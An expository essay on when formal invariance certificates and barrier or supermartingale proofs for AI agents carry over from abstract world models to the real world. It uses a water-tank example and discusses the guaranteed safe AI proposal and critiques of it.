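# Soundness of abstract world-model states used to certify open-world AI agents

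## What an invariance certificate proves, and about what

An invariance certificate is a checkable proof that a system that starts inside a certain set of safe states never leaves it, or that the chance of its ever leaving stays below a stated bound. Control engineers developed the modern form in the early 2000s, with intended uses including air traffic control, autonomous vehicles and life support. Some AI safety researchers now want the same kind of proof for AI agents. The proof is about a mathematical description of the system. Whether it also holds for the real machine depends on how the states in the description correspond to the machine's actual states, which the proof cannot establish.

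### A tank and its description

An agent has to keep the level x of a water tank between 0 and 10. It looks at the level once per step. When x is below 5 its pump adds 0.5, and otherwise the pump removes 0.5. Rain, evaporation and people drawing water change the level by a further amount d, which can lie anywhere between −0.3 and +0.3. The next level x′ is therefore:

x′ = x + 0.5 + d, when x is below 5

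x′ = x − 0.5 + d, when x is 5 or more

These two lines are a world model, a mathematical description of how the agent's actions affect its environment. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form, in which the next state is a function of the present state, the action and a disturbance. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on the state. The tank's policy is the threshold at 5, and its only actions are +0.5 and −0.5.

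The real state of a tank is its complete situation at one moment, whether or not any sensor reports it. Besides the level, this includes the wear on the pump, the charge left in the sensor's battery, a hairline crack near the base and a neighbour walking over to open the drain. An abstract state is the simplified description that the proof uses. It may be a single number, a grid cell such as "level from 4 up to 5", a list of true-or-false facts, or a vector that a neural network produces.

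The state mapping is the rule or relation that matches real states to abstract states. An abstract state's fiber is the set of all real states that the mapping matches to it. For example, the fiber of the cell [4,5), which includes 4 but not 5, contains tanks at 4.0 and at 4.9, with working pumps and with seized ones. A proof over cells treats all of these states alike.

### One step, then all the others

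A set of states is invariant if the system never leaves it once inside. This is a stronger condition than not having failed yet. The tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car on a race track, which its world model reduces to five numbers: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. A fast car pointed at the edge can still be on the track when no braking or steering would keep it there, so the largest safe set that Wang and colleagues compute shrinks inward from the track boundary as speed increases.

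For the tank, cells of width 1 are enough. From [4,5), the next level is at least 4 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 4.2 and less than 5 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 5.8. From [5,6), it is at least 5 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 4.2 and less than 6 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 5.8. The same calculation works for the neighbouring cells.

| Present cell | Pump | Next level | Cells within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3,4) | adds 0.5 | [3.2,4.8) | [3,4) and [4,5) |
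| [4,5) | adds 0.5 | [4.2,5.8) | [4,5) and [5,6) |
| [5,6) | removes 0.5 | [4.2,5.8) | [4,5) and [5,6) |
| [6,7) | removes 0.5 | [5.2,6.8) | [5,6) and [6,7) |

Both middle cells lead into [4.2,5.8), which lies inside [4,6). So [4,6) is invariant, and a tank level that starts there stays at least 4 units from either limit. The full range from 0 to 10 is also invariant, because at both ends the pump moves the level inward by more than the disturbance can move it outward, but the invariance of [4,6) gives a stronger guarantee.

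Working with cells loses some information. According to the first row, a tank in [3,4) may stay there, and since the same row applies at every step, the abstract model allows it to stay there forever. Under the equations, the tank gains at least 0.2 per step and leaves within five steps. A model that allows everything the system can do, and usually more, is called an over-approximation. The extra behaviour can make a proof fail when the system is safe, but it cannot make a proof succeed when the system is unsafe.

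The calculation does not involve time, which makes this approach appealing for an agent that runs indefinitely. The tank starts inside the set and every step from inside ends inside, so by induction it is still inside after ten million steps. Wang and colleagues describe this as replacing a condition on whole trajectories with a condition on single points. Testing does not allow this replacement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions, but the inference may no longer hold if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars. Žikelić and colleagues note that methods that approximate the system afresh at each step accumulate errors, so the approximating model has to grow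 with the number of steps it must cover.

The set [4,6) is forward invariant, meaning that it is invariant under one fixed policy, so a retrained agent with a different threshold would need a new proof. A set is control invariant, which is a weaker property, if at every state in it some available action keeps the system inside. Control invariance still holds when the policy changes, but the system is only sure to stay inside if something else chooses a safe action whenever the agent does not.

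### Barrier functions and supermartingales

A barrier function gives the same guarantee without cells. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive on the certified set and negative outside it. In discrete time, it must satisfy h(x′) ≥ β(h(x)) at every state x in the set, where β is a strictly increasing function with β(0) = 0. Since β(h(x)) is never negative in the set, h cannot become negative at the next step. In continuous time, the condition is dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)), where α is a function of the same type, so h can decrease only at a rate whose limit shrinks to zero as h does.

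For the tank, we can use h(x) = 1 − |x − 5|, which is nonnegative exactly when x is between 4 and 6. From any level in that range, the next level is within 0.8 of 5, so h(x′) is at least 0.2. Because h never exceeds 1, β(r) = 0.2r satisfies the inequality everywhere in the set.

If the conditions are too weak, an unsafe system can satisfy them. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, by Prajna and Jadbabaie, uses the opposite sign (B is zero or negative at the start and positive on unsafe states) and requires only that B not be increasing where it equals zero. Prajna's 2005 thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, gives a counterexample. Let x grow at a constant rate of 1 from a start at or below −1, and let every x ≥ 1 be unsafe. B = x³ meets all the conditions because its slope at zero is zero, yet x still enters the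 unsafe region. Prajna fixes this by requiring a non-zero gradient wherever B is zero. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) requires B to be strictly decreasing there, which also excludes the example. The flaw was in the proof rule, so a mathematician could find it without examining the machine.

A supermartingale certificate is for systems with randomness. If a cloudburst can add any amount of water, however improbable, no bounded range of levels is invariant, and the best possible guarantee is a small probability of leaving the range. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) starts from the simplest rule, which needs a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside the set, and satisfies E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) inside it, where E is the expected value. The probability of ever leaving the set is then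 at most the value of V at the start.

A non-negative quantity that starts at 0.01, and whose expected value never rises, has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 1. Abate and colleagues illustrate the rule with a random walk that goes up by one with probability 0.51, goes down by one with probability 0.49, and stops for good at zero. For a walk that starts at 10, their function V bounds the chance of ever reaching 50 at about 0.38. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) describes looser certificates that let the expected value grow by a controlled amount at each step, but these bound the risk only over a finite number of steps.

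Barrier functions and supermartingales still depend on a state mapping, even though they involve no cells. In rough terms, *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes an abstraction as a finite graph that replaces the original model and formally corresponds to it, and a certificate as a function on the original model's states, which avoids the graph and its potentially unmanageable size. But the original model's states are themselves abstractions of real states. The level x, for example, is an abstract state of the real tank. Its fiber includes both a tank with a seized pump and one with a working pump, so h(x) is the same for both.

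### A guarantee relative to a model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to build AI safety on proofs of this general type, under the name guaranteed safe AI. Their scheme has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system affects the world outside it;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which supplies an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

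For the tank, the world model is the pair of equations and the range for d, the specification is that x must stay between 0 and 10, and the verifier is a few lines of arithmetic.

Much depends on the words "relative to", as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Their definition adds that the model should cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification and over-approximate those effects where feasible. The definition cannot ensure that a given model meets this requirement. They also rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would provide.

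A footnote in the same paper shows how model error can weaken a guarantee over time. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification over n steps of the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The real system then meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 37 per cent after 1,000 steps and below 0.01 per cent after 10,000. The true probability may be much higher, since not every modelling error leads to harm, but the proof doesn't guarantee anything above the bound. Invariance certificates are therefore most vulnerable to small, recurring model errors when an agent runs indefinitely, which is also when they have the most to offer.

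### The open world

An open world is an environment whose objects, causes and events nobody can fully list when designing the system. Most places where people want to use autonomous agents are open worlds. Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume that conditions will shift, because powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

Even the tank is open in this sense. Suppose the level sensor jams at 4.5 when the true level is also 4.5. The agent keeps adding 0.5 per step, the level rises by between 0.2 and 0.8 each time, and the tank passes 10 between the 7th and the 28th step, even though every entry in the table of cells is still correct. If instead the crack near the base opens and drains a further 0.2 per step, the conclusion still holds, because [4,6) remains invariant for disturbances of up to 0.5 in either direction. If the leak drains 0.3, a tank at level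 4 can drop to 3.9 in one step, so the certified set is no longer invariant.

*A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* describes a backup controller for a water tank pump, among other systems. At each time step, a switching program samples the state of the plant and checks whether the advanced controller could take it out of the certified region before the next decision. If so, a baseline controller takes over. The advanced controller therefore doesn't have to be trustworthy, but the sampled state and the model used to look one decision ahead still have to be right.

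A good record of prediction does not establish that the abstraction is sound either. The two equations may have bracketed every reading for years before the crack opens. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, argues that a world model's safety cannot be inferred from its predictive accuracy alone, because errors in observation, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes one response, in which agents refine a predictive model as they interact with their environment and build a symbolic abstraction on which verification can operate. That would help with a crack once it has shown up in the data. But the proof would then run over learned states, which someone would have to check against the world again each time they changed.

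The designer of the tank could add jammed sensors and cracks to the model, but it would still omit frozen pipes, a second inlet and a sensor that gives correct readings late. There is always another possibility to add, so a proof that required a complete list could never be finished. What must be true of the real tank for this proof to apply to it?

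## The conditions a sound state mapping must meet

A proof about cells holds for a real tank only if the mapping from tanks to cells satisfies four conditions. These conditions also apply to a robot or a software agent, because none of them depends on what the states are made of. The certified set is a set of abstract states, all labeled "safe", that is invariant in the model.

- The start condition: every real state in which the system can start matches an abstract state in the certified set.
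- The step condition: suppose a real state matches a certified abstract state, and the agent takes the action that its policy assigns to that abstract state. Every real state that can come next then matches some abstract state that the model lists as a successor.
- The label condition: no unsafe real state matches an abstract state with the label "safe".
- The run-time condition: the abstract state that the agent computes while it runs, and on which it bases its action, matches the real state.

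### Why invariance carries over

Assume for now that each real state matches exactly one abstract state. Let xₙ be the real state after n steps and aₙ the abstract state that matches it. The claim is that aₙ lies in the certified set for every n.

The case n = 0 is the start condition. Now suppose that aₙ lies in the certified set. By the run-time condition, the agent computes aₙ and takes the action specified for aₙ in the model. By the step condition, aₙ₊₁ is one of the successors listed for aₙ in the model. The certified set is invariant in the model, so it contains all of these successors, including aₙ₊₁. By induction, the real state always has a match in the certified set. Every abstract state in that set is labeled "safe", so by the label condition the real system never reaches an unsafe state.

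The argument does not need the model to be accurate, only to be an over-approximation.

Computer scientists call a relation that satisfies the step condition a simulation relation, because the model can match every step of the real system. *S³* (Peper, Gast and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of a sound abstract model on this idea. The cells must cover all real states and all real starting states, and a cell's listed successors must cover every point the dynamics can reach from it in one step. The definition does not mention safety labels, so anyone who uses such a model in a safety proof has to check the label condition separately.

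An invariance proof could in principle rest on less. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, compare three relations between a model and a real system:

- Under reachset conformance, the model's range of possible outputs at each time step contains every output that the real system can produce at that step.
- Under trace conformance, the model can reproduce each whole sequence of outputs.
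- Under simulation conformance, it can reproduce the sequence of internal states as well.

Their example is a pendulum at rest that receives one push of size a, to the left or to the right. In their equations the first two readings after the push are equal, so both are a or both are −a. The ranges for the separate time steps also allow a followed by −a, which never happens. If the only question is whether the pendulum swings past some limit, this extra sequence does no harm, and reachset conformance is enough to transfer the answer. Claims about the order of events need trace conformance. The step condition is stricter than a pure safety claim needs, but a designer can check it one step at a time, without reasoning about whole runs.

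### Starts, labels and sensors

Without the start condition, the empty set would count as a certificate, since no system can leave a set it never enters. In a more practical case, the fast car pointed at the edge of the race track starts on the track but outside the certified set, so the proof does not apply to it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not supply the initial conditions. For example, whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells, which are initial conditions that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics.

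The label condition fails when one abstract state contains both safe and unsafe real states. Suppose an outlet at 5.6 leads from the tank into a neighbour's cellar, and the designer labels each cell by its midpoint. The midpoint of [5,6) is 5.5, so the cell gets the label "safe". The set [4,6) is still invariant, and the proof is still correct about cells, but a tank at 4.9 can rise to 5.7 in one step and flood the cellar. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) rules this out by using cells that each lie wholly inside or wholly outside every region named in the specification. For the tank, that would mean splitting [5,6) at 5.6.

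The jammed sensor breaks the run-time condition because the agent still computes [4,5) after the true level has passed 5. The agent then adds water, although the model assumes that it removes water at that level.

Now suppose the sensor error is smaller, so that the reading can be up to 0.1 too high or too low. A tank at 5.05 may then show 4.97, so it matches both [4,5) and [5,6), and the mapping is a relation rather than a function. An agent that computes [4,5) adds 0.5 to a true level between 3.9 and 5.1. The next level is at least 4.1 and below 5.9, and the next reading is at least 4.0 and below 6.0, so the agent computes a certified cell again. The calculation for [5,6) gives the same range.

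With errors of up to 0.2, the true level still stays in [4,6), but a reading can be 6.1. The agent then computes [6,7), which is outside the certified set. The step condition still holds because the real state has a match in the certified set, but the agent has computed a different match. The threshold policy happens to remove water at a reading of 6.1, so this tank remains safe, but a policy designed only for the two certified cells might take any action at that reading.

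The remedy is to replace "some" in the step condition with "every". Every abstract state that matches the next real state must be among the listed successors, and every abstract state that matches a real starting state must be in the certified set. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) introduced a relation with this stronger property. It also requires the real system and the model to receive the same input. The paper shows why with an example in which two real states share an abstract state, but input 1 moves one onward and input 0 moves the other. Older definitions accept this relation because a suitable input exists for each real state, but a controller given only the abstract state cannot determine which input to use.

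When each real state matches exactly one model state, *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) gives the stronger step condition as H(δₐ(x, u)) ⊆ δ_b(H(x), u). Here H is the mapping, x is the real state, u is the input, and δₐ and δ_b give the possible next states of the real system and of the model.

Reissig and colleagues prove that their relation is sufficient to ensure that anything the controller does on the real system, it could also have done on the model. They also prove that any relation that guarantees this for every possible controller must be of their kind. A weaker relation may be enough for one particular controller, as it is for the threshold policy with the poorer sensor. A designer who expects to retrain the agent has more reason to want the stronger relation.

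### An inlet that nobody modelled

Suppose someone connects a second inlet to the tank, which adds 0.7 per step, and the model does not include it. At a level of 5.9 with zero disturbance, the pump removes 0.5 and the inlet adds 0.7, so the next level is 6.1. The model lists only [4,5) and [5,6) as successors of [5,6), so the step condition fails at once. The level keeps rising by 0.2 per step and passes 10 after 21 steps.

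The simplest repair leaves the two equations alone and widens the range for d. Adding anything from 0 to 0.7 to the old range of −0.3 to +0.3 gives −0.3 to +1.0, which covers an inlet that is open, closed, half open or switching unpredictably between these. With the old pump, no certificate exists for the wider range. When the level is above 5, the pump removes only 0.5 per step while d can add 1.0, so in the model the level can climb by 0.5 per step from any starting level until the tank overflows. The lack of a certificate is correct, because the real tank does overflow.

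A stronger pump solves the problem. If it removes 1.2 per step instead of 0.5, and still adds 0.5 below 5, the cells give:

| Present cell | Pump | Next level | Cells within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3,4) | adds 0.5 | [3.2,5.5) | [3,4), [4,5) and [5,6) |
| [4,5) | adds 0.5 | [4.2,6.5) | [4,5), [5,6) and [6,7) |
| [5,6) | removes 1.2 | [3.5,5.8) | [3,4), [4,5) and [5,6) |
| [6,7) | removes 1.2 | [4.5,6.8) | [4,5), [5,6) and [6,7) |

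Every entry in the last column lies inside [3,7), so [3,7) is invariant. The certified band is twice as wide as before, and the distance to either limit has shrunk from 4 to 3. The cells cause part of that loss, because [3.5,6.5) is also invariant but cannot be built from cells of width 1 with whole-number edges.

Lützow and colleagues automate this kind of repair. Their method keeps an existing model and uses linear programming to find small ranges of uncertainty that let it cover every measured run. The ranges account for unmodelled effects, and the equations keep their physical meaning. But the method can allow only for effects that appear in the measurements, so runs recorded before anyone connected the inlet would produce the old range again. The repaired tank model has the same weakness, since another inlet of the same size could again raise the level by 0.5 per step.

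### The formula in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*

In their ranking of world models, Dalrymple and colleagues place near the top those that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws. A footnote defines the term by a formula, f∘a ⪯ a∘g, with three ingredients:

- f: X → ΔX takes a real state and returns a probability distribution over the next real state.
- a: X → 𝒫A takes a real state and returns the set of abstract states that match it.
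- g: A → ΔA takes an abstract state and returns a probability distribution over the next abstract state.

The compositions read from left to right, rather than in the usual right-to-left order, because f accepts only real states and a outputs sets of abstract states. In f∘a, the real system takes a step, and a then maps the result to the matching abstract states. In a∘g, a is applied first, and the model then takes a step. The symbol ⪯ means that the right-hand side allows for everything on the left.

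The tank's table lists possible cells without probabilities, so for the tank ⪯ means set inclusion. At a level of 4.6 with a disturbance of 0.2, the real step leads to 5.3, so the left-hand side is [5,6). The starting level lies in [4,5), whose successors in the table are [4,5) and [5,6), so the right-hand side contains the left. With the unmodelled inlet and a level of 5.9, the left-hand side is [6,7) but the right-hand side contains only [4,5) and [5,6), so the formula fails.

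Probabilities make the requirement harder to meet. Suppose d is equally likely to take any value from −0.3 to +0.3. A tank at 4.2 has no chance of landing in [5,6) at the next step, a tank at 4.5 has a chance of one half, and a tank at 4.9 is certain to land there. All three states are in the fiber of [4,5), but no single probability is right for all of them. Gracia and Lahijanian therefore assign a set of distributions to each pair of abstract state and action. The model is sound if, for every safe real state in the cell, the true distribution over the next cells belongs to that set. They also make unsafe abstract states permanent, so that a run that has been unsafe cannot later count as safe.

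The terminology can mislead because "reverse simulation" has more than one meaning. Dalrymple and colleagues list it, along with "oplax coalgebra morphism", as another name for a sound abstraction. Peper and colleagues use it for a comparison that measures how much the model allows beyond what the real system does. "Oplax coalgebra morphism" comes from category theory. *Quantitative Simulations by Matrices* (2018) recounts that two classic kinds of simulation, forward and backward, correspond to lax and oplax maps between systems, and that either kind guarantees that the second system can produce every trace of the first.

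The footnote's formula has the backward form. If ⪯ means set inclusion, the formula requires every match of the next real state to be a successor of some match of the current one. If every match of every real start is certified, then by induction every match of every later real state is certified too, including whichever one the agent computes. When each real state has only one match, the formula reduces to the step condition. The formula does not cover starts, labels or the sensor in either case, so a verified abstraction of physics would still need separate arguments for all three.

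### Small errors over long runs

Few designers of open-world agents could show that these conditions hold exactly. How useful an approximate version is depends on whether the error is measured as a distance or a probability.

Peper and colleagues define an approximate simulation relation in terms of distance. A real state may lie up to ε outside its matching cell, and its successor must also have a match within ε. By the same induction as before, the error never exceeds ε. If the tank's mapping is approximate with ε = 0.1, the level always stays between 3.9 and 6.1, and the designer only has to ensure that unsafe levels lie outside that range.

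The chance of a model error accumulates over steps. Dalrymple and colleagues give the lower bound (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the chance of a model error per step and n is the number of steps. If ε is 10⁻⁴ and the agent takes one step per second, the bound is about 0.70 after an hour and 0.0002 after a day (86,400 steps). Keeping the bound at 0.99 would require an ε of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for a day and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a year.

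In general this decay is unavoidable. In *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, Bian and Abate (2017) proved that if two states in a random system can match each other's next-step probabilities to within ε, the probability of any event in the first k steps differs between them by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. They also proved that some pairs reach this limit exactly. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, conclude that the bound is unsuitable for long horizons because it approaches 1 quickly.

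The problem is worse over unlimited time. For any ε above zero, Spork and colleagues give an example of three states within ε of one another whose chances of ever reaching a certain goal are 0, one half and 1. One state cannot reach the goal at all, while another has a small chance at each step and so is certain to reach it eventually. If the goal is an unsafe state, the modelled risk can be zero even though the real system is certain to fail eventually.

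Spork and colleagues also discuss a bound that avoids this. The difference is at most ε times the expected number of steps until the system either reaches the goal or enters a state from which it never can. If an agent's jobs take 500 steps on average to reach one of these outcomes, an ε of 10⁻⁴ adds at most 5 percentage points of risk per job. But the bound assumes that related states agree on whether the goal is still reachable. For an invariance certificate, the goal is an unsafe state and the claim is that no certified state can reach it, so the bound already assumes what the certificate is supposed to establish.

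Supermartingale certificates weaken in a similar way. Suppose the expected value of V never rises in the model but can rise by up to η per step in the real system. To bound the risk over N steps, we can add (N − n)η to the value of V after n steps. This sum is non-negative, and its expected value never rises, because the added term falls by η each step. It starts at V₀ + Nη, where V₀ is the initial value of V, so the chance that V reaches 1 within N steps is at most V₀ + Nη.

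Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018) deliberately use this bound in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. They use the looser finite-horizon certificates, called c-martingales, because a true supermartingale requires a stable system whose noise dies out at its resting point. According to *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025), most existing barrier certificates for random systems are of this type.

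With V₀ = 0.01 and η = 10⁻⁶, the certificate guarantees a risk of at most 1% if the model is exact. At one step per second, the bound for the real system rises to about 9.6% after a day and reaches 100%, where it becomes vacuous, after 990,000 steps, or about 11.5 days. A vacuous bound does not show that the system is dangerous. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) notes that c-martingale methods typically give lower bounds on the probability of staying safe but no upper bounds.

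No useful function V can fall by at least η per step in the model everywhere in the certified set, so this requirement can't be used to build in slack. If a non-negative V started at 0.01 and fell by 10⁻⁶ per step on average, it would reach zero after 10,000 steps, so the system would have to leave the set, on average, within that time.

### A single chance of being wrong

The probability of some model errors does not grow with the number of steps. For example, the power of the tank's pump either lies in the range the model assumes or does not. If it does with probability 99%, and nothing else is wrong, the certificate holds with probability 99% whether it covers a day or a century.

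The difference comes from how errors at different steps depend on one another. Suppose again that the model is wrong with probability 10⁻⁴ at any given step. If the errors are independent, the probability of a day without one is about 0.0002. If they all have one cause, so that the model is wrong at every step or at none, the probability of no error is 0.9999 for any length of time. The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ requires the probability of error at each step to be at most ε, given that no earlier step had an error. If nothing is known about how the errors are related, the guarantee is only 1 − nε, which reaches zero after 10,000 steps, or less than three hours.

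Several methods account for model error once instead of at each step. *Correct-by-Design Control of Parametric Stochastic Systems* (Schön, van Huijgevoort and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a known set contains the system's true parameters, and designs one controller that meets its specification with the required probability for every value in the set. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Symbolic Abstractions with Guaranteed Confidence* (Lavaei and Frazzoli, 2022) builds the abstract model of an unknown system from sampled runs. The resulting controllers keep the system in a safe set over an infinite horizon, with a stated confidence that depends on the sample and not on how long the system runs.

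A single probability of this kind has to cover the whole future. The chance that the equations describe the tank today may be 99%, but the chance that they will still describe it in thirty years is lower, because cracks and new inlets can appear at any time. The per-step calculation is the right one for such changes. An agent in an open world usually faces both kinds of error: its model may be wrong at the start or become wrong later. If the model starts out right with probability 1 − δ, and at each later step stops being right with probability at most ε, it stays right over n steps with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − ε)ⁿ.

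Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, treat model error as uncertainty about which of many theories of the world is true. If one of the theories is true, the highest estimate of harm among them cannot underestimate the risk. Acting on that estimate would often be far too cautious, so they weight each theory by how plausible the data make it, and the resulting bounds hold only with some probability.

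All of their bounds require the true theory to start with some weight. If it starts with none and the observations are independent, the weight moves to the theories closest to it, which may be wrong about harm. For example, if no theory of the tank includes a second inlet, the weight will move to the theory with the most rain as the level rises.

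## Choosing what the world model covers

A designer who knows about the second inlet can add it to the disturbance in the tank model, which requires a stronger pump and widens the certified band to [3,7). The designer could instead make it part of the abstract state, so that each state gives a cell and records whether the inlet is open. If the agent measures the inlet, and the original pump can remove an extra 0.7 whenever the inlet is open, the extra pumping cancels the inflow and [4,6) is invariant again. This requires another sensor and adds a source of error. If the inlet opens or closes just after the agent has read it, the level can end that step as low as 3.5 or almost as high as 6.5.

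The designer can also leave a fact out and assume it never matters, as the tank model does with frozen pipes. Every fact about the tank ends up as part of the state, part of the disturbance or an assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues say the state must at least be detailed enough to express the safety specification. They note that a more abstract state can make verification easier but predictions less accurate.

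Someone also has to vouch for the choice of what the world model covers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) is a guide to safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Its criteria for formal proofs include how well the verified model corresponds to the implemented system and whether a reader can trace the assumptions. Who can vouch for the choice depends on the kind of world model.

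### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded, regardless of how likely success is.

Level 0 has no world model. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and in how engineers built the system. Without abstract states, there is no mapping from the world to those states for anyone to vouch for or for an observation to refute. An accident would show that some assumption was false, but not which one.

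Level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator, such as a neural network that has learned from years of readings to predict the next water level. Its abstract states are vectors learned in training, with no stated meaning, and the only evidence for them is the network's record of predictions. A wrong prediction is evidence against the model, but an engineer cannot tell by inspecting the model whether it allows for a crack.

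Level 2 uses machine learning to generate probabilistic causal models, which set out what influences what, and with what probability. Each model has its own variables and therefore its own abstract states. One might describe the tank by its level alone, while another also includes its inlets. People can test the generator by checking that it assigns enough credence to models that scientists have already written. This test can reveal that the generator overlooks a known theory, but not that it omits something scientists have also missed.

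At Level 3, human experts audit the causal models in full. A hydraulic engineer would read the list of causes and might object that it includes only one inlet. The mapping then depends on the engineer's judgement, which could be proved wrong by a better-informed colleague or by the occurrence of an event that the model rules out. Omissions are harder to catch than mistakes, because every line the engineer reads may be true even if the list is incomplete.

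Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws, in the sense of f∘a ⪯ a∘g. Dalrymple and colleagues consider current physics accurate enough for this in certain domains, since quantum gravity, for example, appears irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification would have to forbid moving the system outside those domains. They expect the computation to be immense and suggest working through intermediate models, much as scientists treat fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. For details they cite Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023), which argues that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence.

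A second inlet is physically possible, however. If the fiber of [5,6) contains every physically possible tank at that level, it includes tanks with open inlets and tanks with a missing wall, and no useful list of successors covers them all. The proof therefore needs a premise that excludes such tanks. This premise doesn't follow from the laws of physics, so somebody has to inspect the tank, and finding another inlet would refute it.

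Level 5 has no world model either, but its specifications must hold in every possible world. "The agent sends no command except +0.5 and −0.5" can meet this standard because it concerns only the agent's output. No one has to justify a mapping of the environment, and a single input that produces a third command would refute it. "The tank never overflows" fails the standard because in some possible worlds a fire engine empties its hose into the tank. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a verifier without a world model can check only how outputs depend on inputs, but safety usually concerns outcomes.

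One system can combine models at several levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest Level 5 for sensors and weaker models for interactions with people. A proof that relies on both is only as well supported as the weaker model. They place hand-built models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. Level 3 seems to fit their definitions better, because engineers can write down a model of an aircraft without deriving it from physics. Where the environment is too complex to model by hand, they suggest having language models write the world model as a program. They would place the result at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

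### People as sets of behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and they note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They instead propose a nondeterministic world model, which gives a set of possible behaviours for each person. Each behaviour may involve chance, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for all of them. The tank model already treats people drawing water as nondeterministic, since it assigns no probabilities to the values of d within its range.

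A larger set of modelled behaviours is more likely to include what people really do, but it makes safety harder to prove. Suppose a car must never touch a pedestrian while it is moving. It brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the model lets pedestrians walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop. Someone who is 9.5 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side can step into its path after 1.5 seconds. Even if the car starts braking the moment they set off, it hits them at about 2.2 metres per second. Under this model, nobody can prove that the car is safe at this speed on a street with people on the pavement.

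At 2.5 metres per second, the car stops within half a second. In that time it travels about 0.6 metres and a pedestrian covers at most 1 metre, so braking whenever anyone comes within 2 metres satisfies the specification. If the model allows every behaviour, including a sprint from behind a parked van, staying parked is the only policy that can be proved to meet the specification. If the specification also forbids contact with a stationary car, no policy can be proved to meet it, because a pedestrian can always walk into the car.

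If the designer assumed that pedestrians stay on the pavement, the proof would be easy at any speed, but the step condition would fail whenever a pedestrian, such as a child chasing a ball, ran into the road.

### The dispute over feasibility

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can find models that are both sound and useful for the systems that matter most. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). One critic, Andrew Dickson, objects that the proofs will concern only simplified and uncertain representations of the world, and that real guarantees would need detailed and complete data about initial conditions. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified its onboard software but had no proof about the physical landing.

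Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing library and likes formal verification, but argues that the time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

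Ammann replies that a model can be right without being exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. For the same reason, designers do not need complete data about initial conditions, only bounds that contain them. This answers Dickson's demand for complete data well, but it does not explain how anyone establishes that the bounds are right. Ammann also cites a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot, whose developers approximated the contact between the ball and the soft rubber with three extra springs. This was good enough to beat most human players. As she acknowledges, the approximation has no certified error bound, so it is an example of useful prediction, not soundness.

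Her other example concerns viruses. Dickson holds that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann proposes the narrower question of whether any protein that the virus codes for can help it through the membrane of a human cell. She argues that if a model of every pair of viral and membrane proteins rules this out, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test is an over-approximation, since it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

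A world model that covers only a virus's own proteins is sound only if the virus has no other way into cells. Hepatitis D violates this condition because it doesn't code for an outer coat and enters liver cells in one borrowed from hepatitis B. A check of its own proteins alone could therefore pass it as safe. A designer could add borrowed coats to the model, but would first have to know about them.

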